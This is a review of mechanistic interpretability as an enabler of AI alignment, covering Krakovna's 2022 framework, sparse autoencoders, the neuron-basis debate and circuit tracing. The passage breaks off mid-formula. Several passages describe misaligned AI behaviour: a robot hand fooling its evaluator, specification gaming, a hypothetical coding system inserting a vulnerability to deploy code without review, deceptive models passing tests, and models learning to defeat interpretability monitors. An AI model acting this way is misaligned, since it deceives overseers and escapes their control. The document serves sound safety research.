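# Mechanistic interpretability as an enabler of AI alignment: Krakovna's 2022 proposal and its progress to 2026

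## What Krakovna's 2022 post says interpretability is for

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by taking apart the computation inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that this takes work because developers decide how a model learns, by designing the training procedure, but do not specify what it learns.

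In June 2022, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, published the blog post "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", which divides alignment research into two kinds. Components are elements of an aligned system, and she names two, outer alignment and inner alignment. Enablers are research directions that make the components easier to get right. She lists mechanistic interpretability first among the enablers, before the study of bad incentives and work on theoretical foundations. On this view, understanding a network helps people align it but does not align it by itself.

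Krakovna gets her two components by comparing three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind. The design specification is what they actually implement, such as a reward function, which scores the system's actions during training. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. She took the terms from a 2018 taxonomy by Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, and they are still taught, for example in PEARLS Lab's *Agent Safety* lecture slides.

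A system is misaligned when its revealed specification departs from the ideal one, which can happen at either of two steps. Outer alignment holds when the design specification matches the ideal, so that the reward function captures what the designers wanted. Inner alignment holds when the revealed specification matches the design, so that the trained system pursues the reward its designers implemented. One of Krakovna's examples, a boat-racing agent, failed at the outer step because its reward function was flawed. Its designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, expecting this to keep it on course, but it scored more by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Researchers call this specification gaming.

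Her main example of the inner step is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent moves through a level past obstacles and enemies. The developers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and continued to the end. Its ability to avoid enemies carried over to the new levels but the goal of reaching the coin did not, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Krakovna points out that this can be worse than incompetence, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may do worse on the intended objective than one that acts at random.

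The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels could not distinguish the goal of collecting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. The coin was always at the end, so rewarding either goal would have given the same reward on every training run and produced the same updates to the network. A test on more levels of the same sort would also have given both goals the same score.

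Moving the coin separates the goals, and Krakovna suggests more varied training data as one mitigation. This works in CoinRun because somebody thought of varying the coin's position, but she grants that it is hard to vary everything that might matter. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a hypothetical case closer to current practice. Developers reward a coding system for each of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that goes live. Its behavior in training fits both the goal of writing good code and the goal of getting pull requests deployed. The difference shows only later, when the developers give the system more permissions and less oversight, and it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

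Looking inside the network might provide a second source of evidence. A network that steers by the coin has to compute where the coin is and use that location to choose the agent's next move, while a network that steers by the end of the level does not need to. In principle, a researcher who could read the computation could tell the two apart on an ordinary training level, without having thought to move the coin. Krakovna does not work through the example this way. A network can also represent a coin without using the representation to choose a goal, so finding a coin detector would be weak evidence unless the researcher could show what drives the agent's actions.

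The case for interpretability is stronger when a system hides what it is doing. Krakovna singles out deceptive models, which pursue an undesired goal and conceal this from their designers. More behavioural tests may not help, since such a model could pass them by acting as an aligned one would. Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue that interpretability can in theory avoid this problem, because the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ. This is an expectation about networks, and even if it is correct, people may not be able to recognise the difference.

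### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A neuron, the smallest unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier layers.

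Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

Two kinds of part do the computing. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head working at one token assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then brings over a mixture of information from them in those proportions. Blocks of neurons, known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, then process each position separately. The residual stream is therefore a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, at any one position

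final vector = token vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

and the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

This sum makes the model easier to reverse-engineer, because a researcher can examine how much a particular head contributed to an answer, or delete that head's term and see what changes. But later layers compute their outputs from the stream, so deleting an early term also alters the terms that follow.

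### Krakovna's claim and her evidence

Krakovna writes that mechanistic interpretability "aims to build a complete understanding of the systems we build". She is more guarded about the benefits, saying the methods "could help" people understand the reasons behind a system's behaviour and "potentially detect undesired objectives". She does not say how complete that understanding must be to detect undesired objectives. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped complete understanding as its goal, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

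She cites three results as evidence. In work on vision circuits, researchers traced how a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows. Work on induction heads, a type of attention head, helps explain how a language model adapts to new context. In fact editing, a small change to a few of a GPT model's weights gave it a false belief that carried over to other contexts. She takes this last result as a sign that a model stores knowledge locally, which would make that knowledge easier to find. All three results concern perception, pattern-matching or factual recall, and none of them identified a model's objective.

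Krakovna notes that similar principles, such as studying circuits, had helped with both vision models and transformers, even though the two are quite different. This makes her "more optimistic" that the methods might also work on whatever architecture advanced systems have. She does not claim that they will, and two architectures are a small sample.

Krakovna also suggests that networks should be easier to interpret if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. This is the idea that any agent learning about the world will arrive at certain concepts, much like human ones. She does not discuss superposition, the hypothesis that networks store features in overlapping directions, or the sparse autoencoders that researchers later used to separate those features.

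### The link to each component

Krakovna explicitly connects interpretability to inner alignment. She lists interpretability tools as one possible mitigation for deceptive models. The tools might detect the deception or supply feedback on the model's reasoning.

Krakovna's post links interpretability to outer alignment only indirectly. By her definition, an enabler is meant to help with the components of alignment, and outer alignment is one of them. The link is more concrete in her discussion of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research agenda from the Alignment Research Center. ELK starts from the fact that people often cannot see enough to judge what a system has done. Krakovna gives the example of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball and whose reward depended on human judgement. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluator as if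 it had grasped the ball.

The proposed remedy in ELK is a Reporter, a part of the model that answers questions about what the model knows. It is hard to train a Reporter to translate the model's knowledge into human concepts, because one that merely produces convincing answers might score just as well in training. If this problem were solved, an overseer would be fully informed about the consequences of the model's actions and could give correct feedback, which would make the reward signal safe to maximise. Interpretability and ELK are both attempts to find information that a network holds but does not put in its outputs, though Krakovna does not present interpretability as the way to build a Reporter.

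Krakovna comes closest to explicitly linking interpretability to outer alignment when she suggests that future interpretability techniques could check that the alignment components avoid bad incentives. These include specification gaming, damaging side effects, tampering with the reward channel and seeking power, all of which she classes under outer alignment. The link depends on tools that did not yet exist when she wrote the post.

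### What became of the idea at Google DeepMind

Krakovna kept giving the talk behind the post, and its terms changed. The Tufts University abstract, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, from when her employer was still called DeepMind, lists outer and inner alignment as the components. The abstract for a later version at the University of Maryland lists "reward design and generalization" instead. The new names seem to refer to the same two steps in words any machine-learning engineer would recognise, and interpretability is still an enabler. Both abstracts also broaden the post's definition of alignment, so that AI systems should do what people want and should "not knowingly act against our interests".

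Her colleagues also called interpretability an enabler, but only a "potential" one. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), first posted that August, reviewed their team's recent work and named three "big bets". These were amplified oversight, which means helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves; frontier safety, which covers tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe; and mechanistic interpretability, "as a potential enabler for both frontier safety and alignment goals".

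They also reported a result that bears on ELK. Some researchers had hoped that a language model contains only a few "truth-like" features, so that one could list them all, find the one that tracks the model's own beliefs and use it to build an honest system. The DeepMind team tried to rebut this by showing many such features, especially ones that track what other agents believe. It did not manage to, and the three think this was probably because its model was too weak to have them. But the team did find many prominent features that behaved like truth in giving consistent and confident answers for a statement and its negation. Several methods for finding a model's knowledge without labelled examples picked out these features instead.

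In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, with Krakovna as a core contributor, that describes interpretability as "a key enabler of many other approaches to AGI Safety". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists this paper as the company's public alignment agenda. The paper's two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, correspond closely to Krakovna's two gaps. Its other enablers, uncertainty estimation and safer design patterns, differ from those in her 2022 post.

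The word "knowingly" is central to the paper's definition of misalignment. A system counts as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse, meaning factors that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put these factors into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict them from the model's activations. The definition therefore depends on what is inside the network. The proposed approach, informed oversight, resembles ELK. People could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output.

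Shah, Irpan and colleagues explicitly state the outer link, which readers of the 2022 post had to piece together. They want interpretability to give overseers information about a system's reasoning. They also want to use it to catch misaligned systems that try to look aligned and to test whether a model's explanation of an answer is faithful to the reasoning behind it. They add that the research "is still quite nascent and has not yet enabled applications like these".

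How much that matters depends on what the interpretation is used for. They accept low-confidence methods for debugging a failure or guiding people who are trying to provoke one, because the interpretation only has to suggest a hypothesis to test. Deciding to deploy a model based on an examination of its internals would require high confidence, and they judge the field "very far" from providing it.

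They also say that two of the uses conflict. If developers train a model on an interpretability tool's signal, the model may learn to defeat the tool, and the developers can then no longer trust the tool to check the finished system. An overseer who uses internal evidence to improve the reward, which helps with outer alignment, may therefore make that evidence less reliable for others who need it to test for inner alignment.

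## Choosing the units to study, from neurons to learned features

Researchers who want to take a network apart must first decide what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the designers built them and each has a single activation to read. This worked for a while in image models, where researchers found neurons that fired for curves, wheels and dog heads. They also found neurons that seemed to respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (2020), the essay in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues proposed studying networks circuit by circuit, made such neurons famous. The best-known one is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars share no underlying feature, as far as anyone can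 tell, and the neuron just ended up responding to both.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several different things. Polysemantic neurons make it harder to inspect a network for signs of what it is pursuing, because the activation alone does not show which of those things the network has detected.

### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation has been superposition. There are more properties worth representing than a layer has neurons, but most are absent from any given input. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction in activation space, rather than its own neuron, and let the directions overlap.

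*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, one stored along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic. The directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, and rotating the axes would separate them completely.

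Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied real overlap in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model takes a list of feature values x, squeezes it into fewer numbers with a matrix W, and tries to recover the original list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x' close to x.

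The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the model stores one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative values.

| Input x | Stored number h | Output x' |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The model recovers either feature when it occurs alone. When both occur they cancel, and the model loses both.

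How much that matters depends on how often both features are active at once. If each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. Each of those inputs produces a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.005. Storing only the first feature (W = [1, 0]) causes errors in 5% of inputs and gives an average error of 0.05, ten times as much. Overlap's advantage shrinks as the features become more common, and the two schemes have the same average error when each feature is active half the time.

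Elhage and colleagues found that models can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, their model stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs like the one above. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This shows that superposition can benefit a network and that training can produce it, but not that it occurs in large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their best validation was the toy model's agreement with the polysemanticity observed in real networks, so the case for superposition in large networks depends on examples like the cat-and-car neuron.

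### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a network has mixed its features together, a researcher needs a way to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network designed to attempt this. It works on activations collected from the first network, which stays unchanged.

Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a longer list of numbers z, which researchers call latents. In the simplest design the encoder multiplies h by learned weights, adds constants and applies ReLU. Each latent also has its own direction, and these directions form the columns of a dictionary D. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of them, ĥ = b + Dz. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective, which is to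 minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latents, weighted by λ. The penalty trains the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and proposes a name for it.

The toy model shows why this can work. Suppose the SAE has two latents, z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), with dictionary directions 1 and −1. When only the first feature is present, h = 1 and the latents are (1, 0). When only the second is present, h = −1 and they are (0, 1). The SAE has split the polysemantic number h into two latents with one meaning each. The latents (2, 1) would also reconstruct h = 1, since 2 − 1 = 1, but their penalty would be three times as large.

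When both features are present, h = 0 and both latents are zero. The SAE then reconstructs the activation perfectly but misses both features, because the first network had already lost them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without having found the features.

The penalty also shrinks active latents. For h = 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z₁)² + λz₁, which gives z₁ = 1 − λ/2, a little below 1. Researchers have tried to avoid this shrinkage by learning a threshold below which a latent counts as off (JumpReLU), or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input (TopK).

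In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to about 131,000 latents and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Its latents fired for inputs such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored how well each unit could be explained, and the median latent got 12 out of 14, while the median neuron got 0.

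About seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of that dictionary's latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

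### Where the dictionaries go wrong

A larger dictionary captures features that a smaller one missed, but it also splits some of the smaller one's latents into several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 latents to 4,096, and one of the three responded mainly to digits. The number of features found for base64 depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so nobody can say which dictionary has the right number.

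Absorption is a worse problem for safety work. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but training favors fewer active latents, so it can build the begins-with-S direction into the dictionary entry for "short". The general latent then stays inactive on that word, even though the model still represents its first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is missing, and the warning applies equally to monitoring a latent labelled "deception".

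Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 latents, only about 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a known failure mode of SAEs. It counts against the idea that an SAE uncovers the network's own parts, though even a feature that recurred every time could have the wrong label.

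A high score for interpretability doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. In a study discussed in the Lamsiyah survey, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In several settings, these SAEs scored about as well for interpretability as SAEs trained on real models. This probably reflects how the score works more than any property of random networks. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and an SAE can find such latents even in an untrained network because different words enter it as different vectors.

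Researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the true features when they use artificial data, because they know what those features are. In one such experiment in the survey, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the 128 true features when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. No one knows the right number of latents to keep for a language model.

SAEs also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. In the method's early days, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction typically made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the point seemed true but that the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. Later designs reconstruct activations better, but whatever the SAE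 leaves out remains unexplained.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

None of this would matter much if SAEs did useful work that other methods could not. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether they did. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the activations, was close to perfect on both the training data and the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. A probe using around 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Some months before its wider change of strategy, the team said it would give SAE research lower priority.

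Other comparisons have been more favorable to SAEs, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the result depends on the baseline. One set of positive results compared SAE classifiers with probes that used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes a better way of combining information from the whole text, much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared.

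Steering has produced an even larger gap. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, measures how well researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language by editing its activations. A simple method, which takes the difference between average activations for different languages and adds it to the residual stream, scored 84.5. The same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the SAE's features caused the lower score. The two methods had different layers to choose from, and the best settings used layer 20 for one and layer 25 for the other, so the result shows only that one complete procedure beat another.

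Both the probe and the language-steering method require someone to know what to look for and supply examples of it. Researchers originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody had thought to label, such as an undesired goal. SAEs might still do this even though they did worse than a probe on harmful prompts, but that result removes the easiest argument for using them despite their drawbacks.

### The case for going back to neurons

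Cammarata, one of the people who first found the evidence for superposition, decided in October 2026 that he had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

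Cammarata's essay also revisits the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could retrieve it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

He attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's neurons to its architecture. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements developed later, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts (one neuron for many kinds of car) instead of mixing unrelated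 ones.

He gives a preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand some 2–4%. Many of the remaining poles seem to him to have developed from a single original function. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

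Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. In 2023, his own project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and definitions, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure progress.

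Goodfire published firmer numbers in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's firings by which other neurons drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

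They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A model given the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers deleted a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second result is more impressive because random text is an easy contrast. Lamsiyah and colleagues would want a description to hold up against passages that resemble the right ones but lack the property it describes.

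Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows program approach the question by studying neurons' outputs. An MLP neuron can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Across the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that neurons respond to only one kind of thing, and explaining why a neuron fired still requires looking at the input.

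In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training anything and found that they steered models about as well as trained methods did. When used to detect harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no labels, but ordinary probes still do better on the same sort of task where they had beaten SAEs.

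### What critics say, and what would settle it

The essay had a mixed reception. Chris Potts of Stanford complained that it was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. According to the headline summary in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because someone can label most of the parts in a machine and still have little idea how it works.

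A more specific objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% limit on added loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, 286,000 is a lot to read for one token. The post also suggests that some of the tidiness in mixture-of-experts models comes from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. This held in two models, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked the one Goodfire used.

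Goodfire's tests also depend on the texts it chose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for trials on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn on the spot, because the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The 2.9% figure is also an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts would barely affect it, even if that behaviour depended entirely on the activations Goodfire removed.

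*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are directions that mix many neurons. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter in modern models is an open question, though he could attribute the AlexNet result to the network's old architecture. Describing neurons also leaves a transformer's attention heads unexplained.

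Researchers who favour neurons therefore need to show that their descriptions stay accurate on unusual and adversarial inputs, and that the weak activations and combinations of neurons they ignore are not responsible for the behaviour an overseer most wants to catch. Researchers who favour learned dictionaries need features that recur across training seeds and disappear when the network's weights are random. Those features also now need to outperform neurons, which require no extra training, at finding something nobody had labelled.

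## Tracing circuits and testing the explanation

Labelling a network's neurons or features shows what the network has detected in an input. Researchers trace the connections between these units to find out how the network uses what it detected to produce an output. A circuit is a group of units and their connections that carries out an identifiable computation.

The best-known early circuits come from InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. One of its middle layers contains a car detector. Olah and colleagues knew which earlier neurons responded to windows and which to wheels, so they could work out the detector's rule from its weights. Each earlier neuron connects to the detector through a small grid of weights, one for each position in the image patch the detector covers. Window neurons excite the detector from the top of the patch and wheel neurons excite it from the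 bottom, so it fires most strongly for windows above wheels.

Researchers worked out the algorithm used by curve-detecting neurons from their trained weights. They then set new weights by hand to implement it and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Many smaller weights in the trained version remained unexplained.

Olah and colleagues liked circuits partly because claims about them are easy to prove wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But the method depends on labeling each neuron clearly. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, a single weight could stand for 25 different connections.

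### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Transformers are harder to read this way because attention moves information between positions, and the route changes with the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, dealt with this by splitting each attention head into two parts. The query-key part decides where to look, and the output-value part decides what to copy from there. For the residual-stream vectors xᵢ at the current position and xⱼ at the same or an earlier one, and leaving out a scaling factor,

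score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) W_O W_V xⱼ

The four W matrices hold the head's learned weights. The first line turns one vector into a query and the other into a key, and gives a high score when they match. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights a(i, j) add up to 1. The second line uses these weights to mix what the head copies.

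The framework's best-known discovery is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "A B … A", it predicts B. Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so adds the information "preceded by Ada" to the residual stream at "Byron". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches a key that means "preceded by Ada". With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

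| Token | Added by the earlier head | Score from the final "Ada" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | nothing relevant | 0 | 1.7% |
| Byron | preceded by Ada | 4 | 94.8% |
| met | preceded by Byron | 0 | 1.7% |
| Ada | preceded by met | 0 | 1.7% |

The output-value part then copies "Byron" into the stream at the final position, which makes it a more likely next word. The circuit needs at least two layers because the second head reads what the first has already written to the stream. The rule doesn't depend on the particular words, so it also works on a repeated string of random tokens.

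In 2022, Anthropic's researchers studied how much induction heads matter to a model's use of earlier text. Throughout training, they measured how much a model's predictions improved as it read more text by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. They also tested which heads showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which the models' use of earlier text improved sharply. One-layer models showed neither change unless the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction.

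Deleting induction heads from small attention-only models also removed much of the benefit the models got from earlier text. For larger models with MLPs, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the models got better at using earlier text. Krakovna's remark that induction heads help explain how language models adapt to new context therefore has strong support in small models and weaker support in large ones.

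### From weights to one prompt at a time

An ideal circuit diagram would hold for every input, like the source code of a program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why such a diagram is hard to get from the weights, even with well-labelled features. Two features can have a large weight between them just because their directions in the residual stream overlap, even if they are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused over millions of tokens.

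Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, avoid some of this difficulty by explaining the model's behavior on a single prompt. They rely on transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, the networks trained to reconstruct their own input. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and tries to reproduce the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

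The researchers first replace all the MLPs with transcoders. Transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the researchers add error terms that correct the differences on the prompt they are studying, which makes the two models agree exactly on that prompt. They also hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The input to each feature is then a sum of the earlier features' activations, each multiplied by its connecting weight. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The full graph of features and connections is too large to read, so the researchers prune those that contribute little to the answer and group features with similar meanings.

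In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas and for states activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California taken from another prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

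This is better evidence than a written explanation from the model, since the model need not mention Texas. But by their own judgement, the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs showed only part of the mechanism. In a smaller test model, the version with transcoders and no error terms chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

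The error terms guarantee the right output on the chosen prompt, but the explanation may not hold for a slightly different one. Ladner and Althoff searched for the paraphrases that changed the features most. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change, scoring the overlap on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.57. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.31, which means about 9 or 10 of the 20 features stayed the same. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. In the GPT-2 experiments, 21% of the one-word swaps changed the model's next-token prediction.

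Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, because the graph does not explain why each head attends to particular positions. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, the LessWrong user nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for queries, keys and values. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active per token, and the researcher can describe a match between positions as a match between features.

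### Circuits made of neurons

Replacement networks would be unnecessary if the original neurons could give equally small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they can in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They tested how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked units by estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb and kept the highest-ranked ones.

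Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were then enough to score nearly perfectly on the team's two tests of a circuit.

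Verb agreement is an easy case, tested on short sentences built from templates. Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. The two teams used different models and different units of analysis, so the intermediate step of identifying the state is less likely to be an artifact of transcoders.

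### What a good circuit has to pass

Arora and colleagues' two tests correspond to asking whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is necessary. They use m for the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. To remove a unit, they set its activation to its average over a dataset. The scores are

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

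completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

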